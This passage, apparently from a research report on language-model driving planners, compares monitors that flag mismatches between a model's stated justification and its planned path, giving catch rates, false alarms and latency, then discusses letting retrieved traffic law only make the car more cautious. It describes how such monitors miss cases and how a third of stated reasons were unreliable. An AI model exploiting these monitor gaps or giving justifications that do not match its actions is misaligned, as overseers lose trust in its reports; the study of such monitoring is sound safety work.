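| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 3.75 seconds |
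| Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 30.5 seconds |
| Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.10 seconds |

Lane information made a large difference. Without it, Claude Opus 5.5 caught 18 mismatches and raised 15 false alarms. Only Jev, which returns probabilities instead of text, was nearly fast enough for a model that plans ten times a second, but about half of its alarms were false. A car at 50 km/h would travel 52 metres while waiting for DeepSeek's answer.

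False alarms would probably be a bigger problem on ordinary roads, where mismatches may be rarer than in this test. If 1% of plans were mismatched and Claude Opus 5.5 performed as it did here, only about 13% of its alarms would be correct. With Qwen3.5-4B, requiring two alarms in a row raised the share of correct alarms from 58% to 88%, but reduced the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

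The alarms have some value for safety. Of the 26 mismatched paths, 7 were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 matching ones. But the tests used recorded examples, so they don't show whether acting on an alarm would prevent crashes.

The monitor can detect when the link from justification to action fails, but a lack of alarms doesn't show that the link works. The monitor also assumes that the stated reason is reliable. In this study, people had to check the reasons by hand, and a third were unreliable. The monitor did not use retrieved evidence.

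### Using the law without depending on the search

Commit2Drive comes closest to a system in which a retrieved law could control the car. Zhang and colleagues connected two simple rules to it, one for red lights and one for imminent collisions. When a rule applied, it determined the decision instead of the language model. In one run this happened in 7,375 steps, and the planned path followed the rules in all but 3. The driving score fell from 53.09 to 51.57, but with only ten routes the drop could easily be due to chance.

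These rules were fixed in advance. A retrieved statute could in principle supply the decision in the same way, if software could translate it into a reliable rule. The removal test would then show whether deleting the statute changed the decision, and forcing the decision would show whether the decision changed the path.

But a car's decision to stop for a school bus shouldn't depend on a search succeeding. If it did, the car would drive past the bus whenever the connection failed or the search returned the wrong section. A safe car needs more than one way to decide to stop, and removing any single source in the removal test may then have no effect.

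Designers can reconcile these aims by letting the retrieved law make the car more cautious but never less. The car would first decide without the law and then apply it, which could change "keep speed" to "stop" but not the reverse. The log would record both decisions, and the screen would show "Stopping because Texas law requires it" only if the law had changed the decision.
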